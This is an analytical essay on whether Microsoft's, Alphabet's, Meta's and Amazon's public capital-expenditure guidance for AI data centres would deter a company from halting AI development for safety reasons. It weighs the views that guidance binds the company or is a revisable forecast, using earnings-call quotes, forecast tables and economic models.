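# Public capital-expenditure guidance as a commitment to keep scaling AI

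## What spending guidance is and what the four companies have forecast

Capital-expenditure guidance is a company's public forecast of how much it will spend on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings and machines. Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (the parent of Facebook and Instagram) and Amazon update investors on theirs every quarter. The industry calls these four companies hyperscalers because they run data centres on the largest scale. Most of their capital spending now goes on data centres and the servers and chips inside them, which train AI models and run them for users. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' combined forecasts for the year at $720–740 billion as of the end of October 2026.

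These forecasts may matter for AI safety. A company that concluded that its AI work was dangerous might want to stop it suddenly, weeks after telling investors that it would spend tens of billions of dollars more. Investors could see the stop as a broken promise, and the company could keep going to avoid that reaction. People can disagree about how strong this effect would be, but their arguments are hard to follow without knowing what goes into a forecast and exactly what the company would be stopping.

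### Capital expenditure, profit and free cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets it expects to use for years, such as servers. A company subtracts the whole amount of a salary or an electricity bill from its profit for that quarter, but it spreads the cost of a server over the time it expects to use it, about six years, and subtracts a part each quarter. This is called depreciation. Because the company spends the cash long before it has subtracted the full cost from its profit, it can report a large profit in a quarter when it spent more cash than it took in.

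In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion of cash, and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was therefore minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet still reported a profit of $26.2 billion that quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Depreciation of property and equipment reduced that profit by only $8.4 billion. Alphabet raised more than enough to cover the cash gap by issuing $28.7 billion of notes and selling $12.4 billion of new shares.

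Amazon and Meta also had negative free cash flow that quarter. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies together had $62.4 billion left after capex over twelve months, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. This has some bearing on the argument about halts, because a company that has to sell bonds and shares to pay for its data centres has more reason to care what investors think of its forecasts than one that can pay with its own cash and disregard investors for a good while.

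### The earnings call and the consensus

Companies usually give guidance on the day they publish quarterly results, either in the written release or on the earnings call, a conference call between senior managers and analysts from banks and research firms. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 4 February, followed the usual order. The head of investor relations began with a legal notice that actual results could differ materially from the managers' forecasts, adding, "We undertake no obligation to update any forward-looking statement." Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, then reviewed the business and forecast capex of $175–185 billion for 2026. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, went through the accounts, repeated the forecast and cautioned that equipment supply, component prices and the timing of payments could all change the final figure.

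Several analysts then asked about the spending. Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked how it was split between buildings and shorter-lived equipment. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked whether Alphabet worked back from a target for profit or free cash flow. Ashkenazi did not name a target. She said managers estimate what each proposed investment could return, look at cash flow and the balance sheet, then set a total for the company and divide it among the businesses. They also monitor how conditions change through the year.

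Analysts also publish their own estimates, which data firms average into what investors call the consensus. A result counts as good or bad largely by comparison with that average. For example, Kataria (2026) reports in *Alphabet postQ* that Alphabet's revenue of $119.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 was 2.2% above the consensus compiled by Visible Alpha, a data service.

Analysts also estimate capex, and a company's forecast can differ widely from their average. In April 2026 Microsoft told investors to expect capex of $190 billion for the calendar year. The average estimate had been $152 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), and $154.6 billion according to SiliconANGLE (2026); the two outlets presumably drew on different sets of analysts. Analysts tend to move their estimates towards a company's guidance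 once it is published, so later quarters are judged partly against that guidance.

Actual spending often differs from that benchmark for mundane reasons. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when analysts had expected $34.9 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. In the third quarter it again spent less than analysts had predicted, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). A shortfall of a few billion dollars in one quarter is therefore not unusual, and an outsider could not infer from it that a company had stopped scaling AI.

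### What one figure contains

A capex figure depends partly on accounting choices, mainly about leases. Under a finance lease, a company rents an asset for most of its useful life, or on other terms close to a purchase, and records it much as if it had bought it. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent. *Microsoft*, from the newsletter techstock01, quotes a July 2026 passage that gives Microsoft's rule: "Finance leases are included in capital expenditures while operating leases are not."

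Microsoft's capex for July to September 2026 was $45.2 billion, including $7.4 billion of finance leases, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. That leaves $37.8 billion of assets that Microsoft bought outright, but it paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment that quarter. The $1.6 billion difference is probably due to timing, since a company can receive servers in one quarter and pay for them in another.

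The other companies define capital expenditure differently. Meta's January forecast (Meta, 2026) includes "principal payments on finance leases", the part of each lease payment that reduces the debt, excluding interest. Amazon forecasts "cash CapEx". Alphabet reports its purchases of property and equipment. Adding the four figures together therefore combines slightly different quantities, so the total gives the right order of magnitude but is a poor measure of small changes.

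These figures barely include some AI infrastructure, at least for now. Fitzgerald describes data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. Meta owns a fifth of them and will put up 20% of the money, then pay to lease the buildings, from 2028 in one case and 2029 in the other. Fitzgerald is not sure whether even the 20% will appear in Meta's reported capex.

The period each figure covers also needs checking. Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so the third calendar quarter of 2026 is its first quarter of fiscal 2027. Microsoft spent more than $145 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. By October, its forecast for calendar 2026 was about $170 billion. Both numbers are correct, but they overlap only in the first six months of 2026.

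The spending is split between short-lived equipment and longer-lived data centres. In Alphabet's third quarter, about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of around six years, and 35% went on data centres, whose parts last from seven to forty years. Microsoft put roughly three-quarters of its capex that quarter into short-lived assets, mainly processors. The split affects how quickly a company could change its spending plans, because it buys servers in batches and can shrink the next one, whereas a half-finished building is of little use.

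### The forecasts for 2026 and the first words on 2027

The table gives each company's forecast for calendar 2026 as it stood after each round of results. Alphabet's first entry is from its 4 February call, which is part of the January round.

| Capex forecast for 2026, $ billion | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 (inferred) | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
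| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (outside estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Alphabet's first two entries come from its own calls, the second from *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (Alphabet, 2026), and Capital Brief (2026) reported the July increase. Meta's January and July ranges come from its results releases, the July one from Meta (2026). *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026) gives the April figures for Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft's July number is from Quartz (2026) and its October number is from Chittum. The remaining entries, and all the totals except April's, are from Fitzgerald. They include the January figure for Microsoft, which is an estimate and not company guidance. Amazon's April entry is inferred from the $725 billion total that Tom's Hardware took from the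 *Financial Times*, which is consistent with the high ends of the other companies' forecasts only if Amazon's was still $200 billion.

Alphabet and Meta raised their spending guidance substantially in nine months. Alphabet's October range was entirely above its February range, and the bottom of Meta's October range was the top of its January range. Microsoft lowered its guidance after April, more because of lease accounting and late deliveries than because it decided to build less.

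Some of the increases reflect an acquisition or higher component prices rather than extra computing capacity. In April Alphabet raised its range by $5 billion to include Intersect, a developer of data-centre and energy infrastructure that it had just bought. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion forecast to higher prices for memory chips and other components, and Meta also gave higher component prices as one reason for its increase. If chip prices fell, a company could spend less than it forecast and still install everything it had planned.

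Spending has nevertheless grown greatly since 2023. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, based on Fitzgerald's statement that the $210 billion they spent in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 84% of the 2024 total. They spent $410 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is nearly three times the 2024 figure. Fitzgerald puts their total capex to date at a little over $2 trillion, with about a quarter of that spent in the first nine months of 2026.

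Guidance for 2027 so far includes no figures. Alphabet was the first to give any, on its April call, when Ashkenazi said "we expect our 2027 CapEx to significantly increase compared to 2026". When Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked for more detail, she said a figure would come on a later call. Alphabet had still not given one by October, when it repeated that it continued to expect capex "to increase significantly in 2027". Amazon told investors in October that it would "expect to spend meaningfully more in 2027". After Microsoft's July call, Foley (2026) concluded in *Microsoft* that the company's heavy spending would continue for the foreseeable future. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending will likely reach a trillion dollars in 2027, barring some serious "pacing" of the AI market.

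These loose phrases may matter more to a halt than the exact figures in the table. By the end of September, the four companies had spent over $515 billion of their 2026 total, which left very roughly $205–225 billion for the last quarter. A company that halted in December 2026 could hardly miss its forecast for that year by much. It would be departing from what it had said about 2027, and "significantly" and "meaningfully" are vague enough to leave much room for argument about what counts as a departure.

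### Three kinds of halt

A halt here means a sudden stop to AI development for safety reasons. A company could stop several different activities, which affect capex in different ways.

In a training halt, a company starts no new large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but its existing models keep answering users. A halt at Alphabet would affect the use of computing power that management puts first. Asked in April how he divided scarce capacity, Pichai said he started with what Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, needed to develop and train frontier models. But the spending also serves Search, advertising and cloud customers, who include other leading AI laboratories. Alphabet could therefore stop its own training and still rent out chips that others use to train models.

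In a release halt, the company puts no new models on the market, but it may keep training, and its researchers keep using the chips. It loses the revenue from new products and probably some customers, who can switch to a rival with a newer model.

In a construction halt, the company stops building data centres and ordering equipment for them. Of the three halts, only this one reduces capex by definition. It is also the slowest to affect AI development, since the company can train its next model on chips it already owns. A training halt would most directly prevent a dangerous model from being created, but it would contradict a spending forecast less plainly than a construction halt would. Arguments that guidance stands in the way of "stopping AI" often depend on treating the two halts as the same, or on showing that a training halt would soon force a construction halt.

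### An inequality for weighing a halt

The different claims about guidance are easier to compare with a little notation. The inequality below is a device for sorting them, made for the present discussion; it does not come from the literature, and no company is known to decide this way. A company halts if

B + S > R + C + L

where every term is the company's own estimate, in money, of the difference between halting and carrying on:

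- B is the value it puts on avoiding the danger.
- S is the spending it saves.
- R is the reputational cost, meaning what it loses with investors because it departed from what it had told them.
- C is the cancellation cost, meaning what it pays or writes off to get out of contracts and unfinished buildings.
- L is the business it loses to rivals.

The terms depend on the kind of halt. A release halt saves little capital spending, so S is small, while L could be large. A construction halt makes S large but also adds C. If one company stops alone, its rivals may take its customers and may also create the danger it wanted to avoid, which would raise L and lower B.

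R includes only the part of a share-price fall that would not have happened if the company had never given a forecast. If a company announced a halt and its shares dropped by a fifth, some of the drop would reflect expected losses of business (L) and some write-offs (C), so R would be less than the full drop.

The inequality also makes precise the claim that guidance deters a halt. R changes the decision only when B + S exceeds C + L, but by no more than R. In a hypothetical case where B is 60, S is 30, C is 40 and L is 35, B + S is 90 and C + L is 75, a margin of 15. The company carries on if R is 20 and halts if R is 10. If L were 95 instead, the company would carry on even with R at zero, so its forecast would not affect the decision. A large reputational cost is therefore not enough to show that guidance prevents a halt, because the other terms must also be close enough to balance for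 R to change the decision.

There are three views of how far guidance commits a company to spending. The first is that a public forecast binds the company because investors treat it as a promise. R is then large and can decide the outcome. The second is that guidance is a forecast the company may revise whenever circumstances change. R is then close to zero, and it could even be negative, since investors who already think the spending excessive might welcome a cut. The third is that the company's contracts bind it, above all its purchase commitments, which are signed obligations to buy goods, capacity or energy in future. C is then the term that matters, and guidance mostly reflects what the company already owes.

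None of the three is mainly about B or L, although either could be larger than everything else in the inequality. A company will keep scaling, regardless of what it has told its investors, if it sees little danger or expects to lose its market to a competitor by stopping.

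## The view that a public forecast binds the company

On this view, a public capex forecast binds a company because its managers have staked their reputation with investors on it, and the reputational cost of abandoning it, R, is large enough to keep them building when they would otherwise stop. Nobody writing about AI governance appears to have made this argument about guidance explicitly. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an essay from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, identifies mistrust between Washington and Beijing as the obstacle to a pause, since neither could confirm that the other had stopped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, says that companies may sharply reduce their investment in scaling if it fails to produce revenue, so they might reverse course whatever they have forecast. The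 case for a binding forecast is therefore an inference from the economics of commitment and from what managers and investors say about their own behaviour.

### Staking a reputation and building capacity

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains how words alone can commit someone. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so proves little, because the seller knows the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he will refuse it, and the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

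The buyer can pledge his reputation in place of the $5,000. Schelling writes that "a loud declaration by itself may provide the commitment" if the buyer would suffer an intolerable loss of prestige by going back on it, if people would be certain to find out, and if the seller understands this. Capex guidance is loud, since anyone can read the figure, and the company publishes its actual spending every quarter. It is harder to say whether the company would suffer an intolerable loss by departing from its guidance.

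Schelling adds that an "out" weakens a commitment. A union that has insisted on a certain wage, for example, can settle for fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an equivalent wage. Capex guidance has similar outs, since a company that spends less than it forecast can attribute the shortfall to cheaper chips, late deliveries or a switch to operating leases.

Managers who publish a forecast to help analysts may commit themselves without meaning to. Schelling notes that an observer can seldom tell whether someone made such a commitment deliberately or inadvertently.

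A building commits a company in another way. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979), a working paper that became a journal article in 1980, considers an established company that wants to influence a rival's decision to enter its market. Suppose a unit of computing costs $6 to install and $3 to run. A company that has installed nothing needs a price of at least $9 to supply it. Once the company has spent the $6, which it cannot recover, it will keep supplying at any price above $3. A rival that sees the finished data centre has to expect a price war and may stay out. *Economies of Scale and Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 1981) summarises the model as one in which established companies cannot use threats that they would not rationally carry out after the rival had entered.

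Announcing that the company will build next year doesn't change these costs. Managers may still aim their forecasts at rivals. Rogers and Stocken found that companies in concentrated industries issue gloomier forecasts than analysts do in order to scare off potential competitors, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. A rival that knows this has reason to discount a company's forecasts. Dixit's argument therefore applies to finished data centres and delivered chips, but not to forecasts, whose credibility depends on the company's reputation.

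Reputation is worth most to someone who will deal with the same people again. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which breaking a promise brings a gain today and a loss of trust in later rounds. Suppose investors' trust is worth v to a company each quarter, because they charge it less for capital, and the company loses that trust permanently if it abandons its forecast. If it values a dollar next quarter at d dollars today, then

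R = v × d / (1 − d)

If v is $0.2 billion and d is 0.98, both invented for illustration, R is $9.8 billion if investors never forgive the company but only about $1.5 billion if they forgive it after two years. Suppose that, reputation aside, halting is worth $5 billion more to the company than carrying on (B + S − C − L). The company then carries on if investors never forgive it and halts if they forgive it after two years. How long investors penalize the company can therefore matter as much as how severely they penalize it at first.

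The companies need this trust more now that Microsoft and Meta, like Alphabet, are raising outside money. In late October, Microsoft raised $25 billion in a bond sale and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion in equity, according to Ma (2026) in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*. If doubts about whether Meta would keep its word lowered its share price by 1% before the sale, Meta would raise roughly $950 million less from the same number of shares.

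Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model forecasters who want the market to think them well informed. They call the theory "reputational cheap talk" because a forecast affects the forecaster only through reputation. A company that forecasts its own capex can also protect its reputation by spending the amount it predicted, whereas most forecasters, such as an economist predicting inflation, cannot control the outcome.

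### From a sentence on a call to an expectation

Amazon told investors in October to expect "meaningfully more" spending in 2027 but gave no figure. Analysts still need one, because they value a company by estimating its cash flow for each year, and they have to subtract capital spending to do that.

Earnings calls can substantially change analysts' capex estimates. On 26 January 2026, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) put the consensus for 2026 capex at almost $500 billion for Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft together, and at nearly $110 billion for Meta alone. Otto expected managers' comments on Meta's coming call to strongly influence whether analysts raised or lowered their estimates for the year. Meta then forecast $115–135 billion, a range entirely above the consensus.

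The April calls had a similar effect. According to the newsletter article *Same Capex, Different Denominators*, analysts' models had centred on about $650 billion of hyperscaler capex for 2026, and three weeks later the figure was roughly $725 billion. The article treats the extra $75 billion as committed, although the companies had only changed their forecasts. If investors generally read guidance that way, they will see a later cut as a broken commitment, despite the legal notice at the start of the call.

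Estimates for 2027 were circulating well before the October calls. *Investeringarna bakom AI mattas av i det tysta* (Colliander, 2026) reported the bank UBS's estimates in July. The bond manager PIMCO gives a consensus for the five largest hyperscalers. *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (Reuters, 2026) cites a September estimate from BofA Global Research that covers the usual four companies plus Oracle, and Ma cites a projection for the same five.

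| Estimate of capex, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, from Colliander | 673 | 841 (calculated from the growth rate) | 25% |
| Consensus, from PIMCO | nearly 690 | 870 | about 26% |
| BofA, from Reuters | about 795 | nearly 1,080 | about 36% |
| Projection, from Ma | nearly 800 | 1,000 | about 25% |

All four imply that spending will grow by at least a quarter, which is far more definite than anything Amazon or Alphabet has promised for 2027. A precise benchmark makes a departure easier to see, which strengthens the case that guidance binds. But the company can reply that the number was never its own, and analysts disagree about it by more than $200 billion. Analysts also revise their forecasts when there has been no halt. By 12 November they were trimming their trillion-dollar forecasts, even though companies that rent out chips reported customers lined up for years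 (Thoelcke 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*).

The same estimates go into the valuation of other companies, because suppliers earn revenue from this capex. Alphabet recently put 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment. If the five companies in BofA's estimate put the same share of their total 2027 capex into such equipment, suppliers would take in about $700 billion from them. This is a rough indication of how much supplier revenue depends on the forecasts, since Amazon also spends on warehouses. According to Colliander, the dominant assumption in the market for two years had been that the four hyperscalers would keep accelerating their construction of data centres and that this would guarantee their suppliers' growth.

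Lenders also commit money on the strength of these forecasts. PIMCO counts roughly $136 billion of new hyperscaler bonds in the part of 2026 it covers, more than in all of 2025, plus $58 billion of data-centre debt. The companies' filings showed $822 billion of future lease payments not yet on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February. A chipmaker's shareholders and a data-centre developer's creditors now have money that depends on a forecast from an earnings call, which many of them will never have heard.

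### How far managers go to meet expectations

The best-known evidence that managers give up real value to satisfy investors is about earnings. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed others. Of those who answered, 86.3% agreed that meeting earnings benchmarks builds credibility with the capital market, and 78% would sacrifice economic value for smoother earnings. If the company looked likely to miss its target near the end of a quarter, about 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research and advertising, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed some value. One executive said that missing the target would mean losing their job.

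Companies that gave a lot of earnings guidance seemed to feel more of this pressure. Among their executives, 92.0% said that meeting benchmarks builds credibility, compared with 75.9% at companies that gave little or none. Similarly, 87.2% said that a miss creates uncertainty about the company's prospects, compared with 69.9%. These differences may arise because a forecast makes it more damaging to disappoint investors, but companies that care more about credibility may also simply choose to give more guidance. Graham and colleagues suggest that guidance would matter because a company that misses a target it gave analysts appears unable to predict its own future, which investors can take as a sign of poor management.

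The executives also said that investors are more forgiving when a miss comes from accounting adjustments rather than the business itself, when the company can confirm its annual forecast, or when other indicators suggest good future earnings. If a company halted construction, its shortfall would reflect a real cut in spending, and it would probably have to withdraw its outlook for the next year, though it could still point to strong customer orders.

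The survey's numbers make its support for the binding view look more direct than it is. It recorded what executives said in about 2003, and only about a tenth of those approached replied. More importantly, the executives were trying to reach earnings targets by spending less, and delaying a project for that reason is part of what a construction halt would require. Hyperscalers have less reason to do this because servers are depreciated over several years, so postponing one raises the next quarter's profit by only about one twenty-fourth of its cost. Still, the survey shows that managers will make sacrifices to meet investors' expectations of profit, but not that they would do the same for expectations of capex.

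Brandenburger and Polak (1996) show in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* that managers who care about the current share price may choose the strategy the market already believes is right, even when their own better information favours another.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Investors think there is an 80% chance that building is the right decision for a company and a 20% chance that halting is. The managers run a private test that identifies the right decision 90% of the time, and it points to halting. That result raises the chance that halting is right to 69%, so managers who cared only about making the right decision would halt.

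Suppose investors cannot see the test result but assume that managers follow it. If the managers announce that they will build, investors infer that the test result matched their own opinion and put the chance that the decision is right at 97%. If the managers announce a halt, investors put it at 69%. The share price is therefore higher after a decision to build, so managers who want a high price today will build whatever the test result. Investors who understand this will learn nothing from the decision.

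Brandenburger and Polak find that the market's opinion may prevail even when arbitrarily many companies with private information face a similar decision. Four hyperscalers could therefore all keep building even if each had worrying results from internal safety tests. But the model does not assume that the companies have issued guidance. If investors would have favoured building without it, the pressure is not part of R. The April revisions show that guidance influences how much investors think a company will spend, but it is much less clear whether guidance influences how much they think the company should spend.

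### Spending as a necessity

Executives often present heavy spending as necessary. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. In October 2026 an analyst asked Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, about the capex the company's growth would require. Jassy called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity", according to Fitzgerald, and said spreading the cost over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in". He added, "We can fund this plan." Amazon also told investors that AWS, its cloud business, could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, partly because of the capacity it was adding. Halting construction would therefore cast doubt on Amazon's revenue forecast as well as its capex forecast.

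Pichai and Jassy were mostly talking about L, the business a company loses to rivals, and they would have had the same reason to build if they had never published a forecast. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes the role of competition explicit by imagining a company with no rivals in AI, which would wait for revenue and adjust its designs rather than lock in several years of capex at once. But an executive who keeps telling investors that spending is necessary, and that underinvestment is the greater danger, will find it harder to present a halt as ordinary caution.

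Some investors say they are counting on the spending. In September, after several AI leaders called for slower development, James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management told Reuters that AI semiconductor and infrastructure stocks had "long priced in an uninterrupted capex boom" and had almost no margin for the industry to limit its own pace. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services said that once OpenAI and Anthropic were public companies, "shareholders are going to be demanding of them to continue to grow". This is close to the binding view, but Carlson was describing a demand for growth, and shareholders can demand growth from a company that has never published a capex forecast.

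Carlson also wanted to see cancelled orders or construction deals, "something concrete" rather than "just talk", before treating the calls for a slowdown as a problem. An investor who takes this view might reasonably discount executives' talk of speeding up as well.

### Who relied on the forecast

A broken forecast resembles a broken promise only if someone relied on it and lost by doing so. It is not clear that the company's own shareholders, the obvious candidates, would lose from a cut in spending. Thoelcke (2026), *Why Microsoft Was Rewarded for Spending Less on AI*, quotes Julian Emanuel of the investment bank Evercore ISI as saying that a reduction in capex "might be good for those stocks", meaning the hyperscalers'. Emanuel worried that AI contributes so much to GDP growth that a cut could slow the whole economy more than the market would like. The investor Jim Lebenthal disagreed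 about the shares, calling Alphabet's and Amazon's refusal to back off on capex "the biggest positive of all".

Suppliers' shareholders have relied on the forecasts more heavily. Humphries was speaking about their shares, not the hyperscalers'. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth told Reuters that investors were punishing suppliers harder because suppliers were more exposed to a slowdown. In Bank of America's July survey, 82% of fund managers called semiconductors the market's most crowded trade, according to Read in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

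Losses to other companies' shareholders pose a serious difficulty for the binding view. If Alphabet stopped building, a chipmaker's shareholders could lose a great deal, but they have no vote at Alphabet unless they also own its shares. Their losses are not automatically a cost to Alphabet, so they do not belong in R.

Some of the suppliers' losses could come back to the company indirectly. Large funds that track the whole market own both Alphabet and its suppliers, and their managers might object to a decision that helped one holding and damaged several others. A chipmaker that had expanded its factories for a customer who then stopped buying might ask for payment in advance next time, or serve other customers first. Suppliers' reliance on the forecast could plausibly harm the company's reputation in these ways, but the harm would probably be much smaller than the suppliers' own losses.

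Investors who funded the build-out, such as buyers of the shares Alphabet sold in the third quarter, have the strongest claim that the forecast was a promise to them. Not all of them would object to a halt. Bondholders may welcome one because it would leave the company more cash to repay its debts, and Kratz thought a credible safety framework would make long-term capex easier to finance. Shareholders who bought for growth have more reason to object, and the company may soon want to sell them more shares. R is therefore likely to be larger for Meta, which still has $95 billion of equity to raise, than for Microsoft, which had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter.

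## The view that guidance is a forecast the company may revise

Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 capex twice in six months, from $190 billion in April to about $175 billion in July and then to about $170 billion in October. If guidance is only a forecast, these cuts are ordinary revisions. Investors would have no promise to enforce, so the reputational damage from a cut, R, would be close to zero, and a company that wanted to stop building could publish a lower number.

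### Expectations, ranges and misses

The language of guidance fits this view. Microsoft said near the start of its July earnings call that its forecasts rest on "current expectations and assumptions" and added, "We do not undertake any duty to update any forward-looking statement" (Microsoft, 2026). It used the same sentence in January (Microsoft, 2026), and Alphabet's notice in February was almost identical. This is boilerplate, probably not drafted with an AI halt in mind. Still, investors hear before every forecast that the company does not even promise to tell them when the forecast goes out of date.

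Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, gave three capex forecasts on the July call, which were vaguer for later periods. She expected "over $50 billion" in the next quarter and "approximately $175 billion" in calendar 2026. For the fiscal year ending in June 2027, she tied the forecast to demand and said only that capex would grow "given demand signals across our portfolio".

Meta and Alphabet give ranges, which leave some room for error. Meta's range narrowed as less of the year remained to predict, from $20 billion wide in January and April to $15 billion in July and $10 billion in October. Alphabet's was still $10 billion wide in late October. Rijo calculates that Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter to finish within its range. The company has less room than that width suggests, because it spent a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter and would end the year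 nearly $12 billion below the range if it spent the same again.

Microsoft has missed its quarterly forecasts by about $5 billion in both directions. In the third quarter of 2025 it spent $34.9 billion after predicting $30 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company. A year later it spent $45.2 billion after predicting more than $50 billion. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Hood attributed the second miss to other companies delivering capacity late. That day Microsoft also cut its annual forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. The cut was about the size of the quarter's shortfall, so Microsoft seems to have subtracted the shortfall from the annual figure.

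### How much a frequently revised figure promises

After publishing their first forecasts for 2026, the four companies had eleven opportunities to revise them by the end of October and did so eight times (assuming that Amazon did not change its forecast in April). An investor who sees a revision most quarters can infer very little about a company's reliability from one more. A dividend cut, by contrast, is alarming because many companies hold their dividends steady for years despite having the chance to cut them every quarter.

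Six of the eight revisions, however, were upward. Someone who promises a charity $100 and gives $120 has not broken the promise, and investors may similarly read a capex forecast as a minimum. If they do, they cannot learn from a long run of increases how they should interpret a cut.

Microsoft made both downward revisions, and neither came from a decision to build less. In July it lengthened the period over which it expects to use its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease used to cover a building's whole expected life and now covers only 60% of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which the company excludes from its capex figure. Hood said that Microsoft's investment expectations were otherwise unchanged, and CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, described them as largely intact.

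The October cut was mostly a postponement. According to *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长 全年资本支出约为1700亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, Hood expected capex to accelerate in the first half of calendar 2027, partly because the delayed capacity would arrive then.

A defender of the forecast view can answer that the six increases are not independent pieces of evidence, because Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were all responding to the same surge in demand for AI and, in part, to the same rise in component prices. If demand had collapsed, the same habit of updating would presumably have led to a series of cuts. This answer is reasonable, and the record shows that the companies revise their guidance when circumstances change, as they would revise a forecast. But the record gives much less reason to think that investors would treat a large cut as routine, since none of the four companies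 made one in 2026.

### The value of being able to stop

A company also has a financial reason not to promise its spending in advance, because a promise would limit its ability to delay, shrink or abandon an investment. Economists call this ability a real option, by analogy with a stock option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell a share.

Suppose a company plans to buy $20 billion of chips in two orders of $10 billion each. There is a 60% chance that demand will be strong, in which case each order will bring in $14 billion, and a 40% chance that it will be weak, in which case each will bring in $5 billion. The company finds out which after the first order arrives. It can sign for both orders now, or sign for one and decide about the other later. (All the numbers are invented.)

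| Profit or loss, $ billion | Strong demand (60%) | Weak demand (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign for both orders now | +8 | −10 | +0.8 |
| Sign for one, then decide | +8 | −5 | +2.8 |

Waiting to place the second order is worth $2 billion to the company, because it gives the company a 40% chance of avoiding a $5 billion loss. The company should sign for both orders now only if the supplier offers a discount of more than $2 billion, or if the company would otherwise lose its place in the queue for chips.

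Now suppose that the company has told investors it will spend the full $20 billion, and that going back on this would do $3 billion of damage to its reputation (R). It would still cancel the second order if demand were weak, but it would save only $2 billion instead of $5 billion, and the expected value of waiting to decide would fall from $2.8 billion to $1.6 billion. If R were above $5 billion, the company would buy the chips even when it expected to lose money on them. Managers who want to stay free to change plans have a good reason to say "approximately" and "we expect", because a loosely worded forecast keeps R low.

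Microsoft has told investors that it can slow its capital spending if demand changes. On the July call, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked how the company would protect itself if the industry turned out to have built too many data centres or chips. Hood replied that most of the money goes on processors, which Microsoft can order at fairly short notice, and that "if the demand environment changes, you just slow down" that part. Land and buildings are a smaller share of the cost, and she called spending on them "actually quite flexible", because Microsoft can change the timing of construction or fill a finished building with processors in stages. She added that the company can "late bind" the more expensive components, meaning commit to them as late as possible.

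Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that "all of us" were reading about 1873, apparently referring to the financial panic that followed a boom in American railway building.

Hood had an obvious interest in stressing how easily Microsoft could stop, because Moerdler was worried about overbuilding. She gave no figure for how much the company could cut or how quickly. Her answer is therefore better evidence of what investors have been told than of how easily Microsoft could cut spending. Shareholders have heard from the chief financial officer that the company will buy fewer chips if demand weakens, so they could hardly accuse it of breaking its word if it did.

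### Forecasting to find out what investors think

There is some evidence that managers publish capex forecasts partly to learn from the response. Jayaraman and Wu (2020), in *Should I stay or should I grow?*, found that US managers who issued forecasts between 2003 and 2015 tended to raise capex for the year when the stock market had reacted well to the forecast and to lower it when the market had reacted badly.

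Managers can learn from their company's share price because some traders know things that the managers don't. An investor who has talked to dozens of cloud customers may have a better idea of future demand than a company that mostly hears from its own customers. If that investor and others with similar knowledge sell after the company forecasts $50 billion of capex, the price falls and the managers have reason to reconsider.

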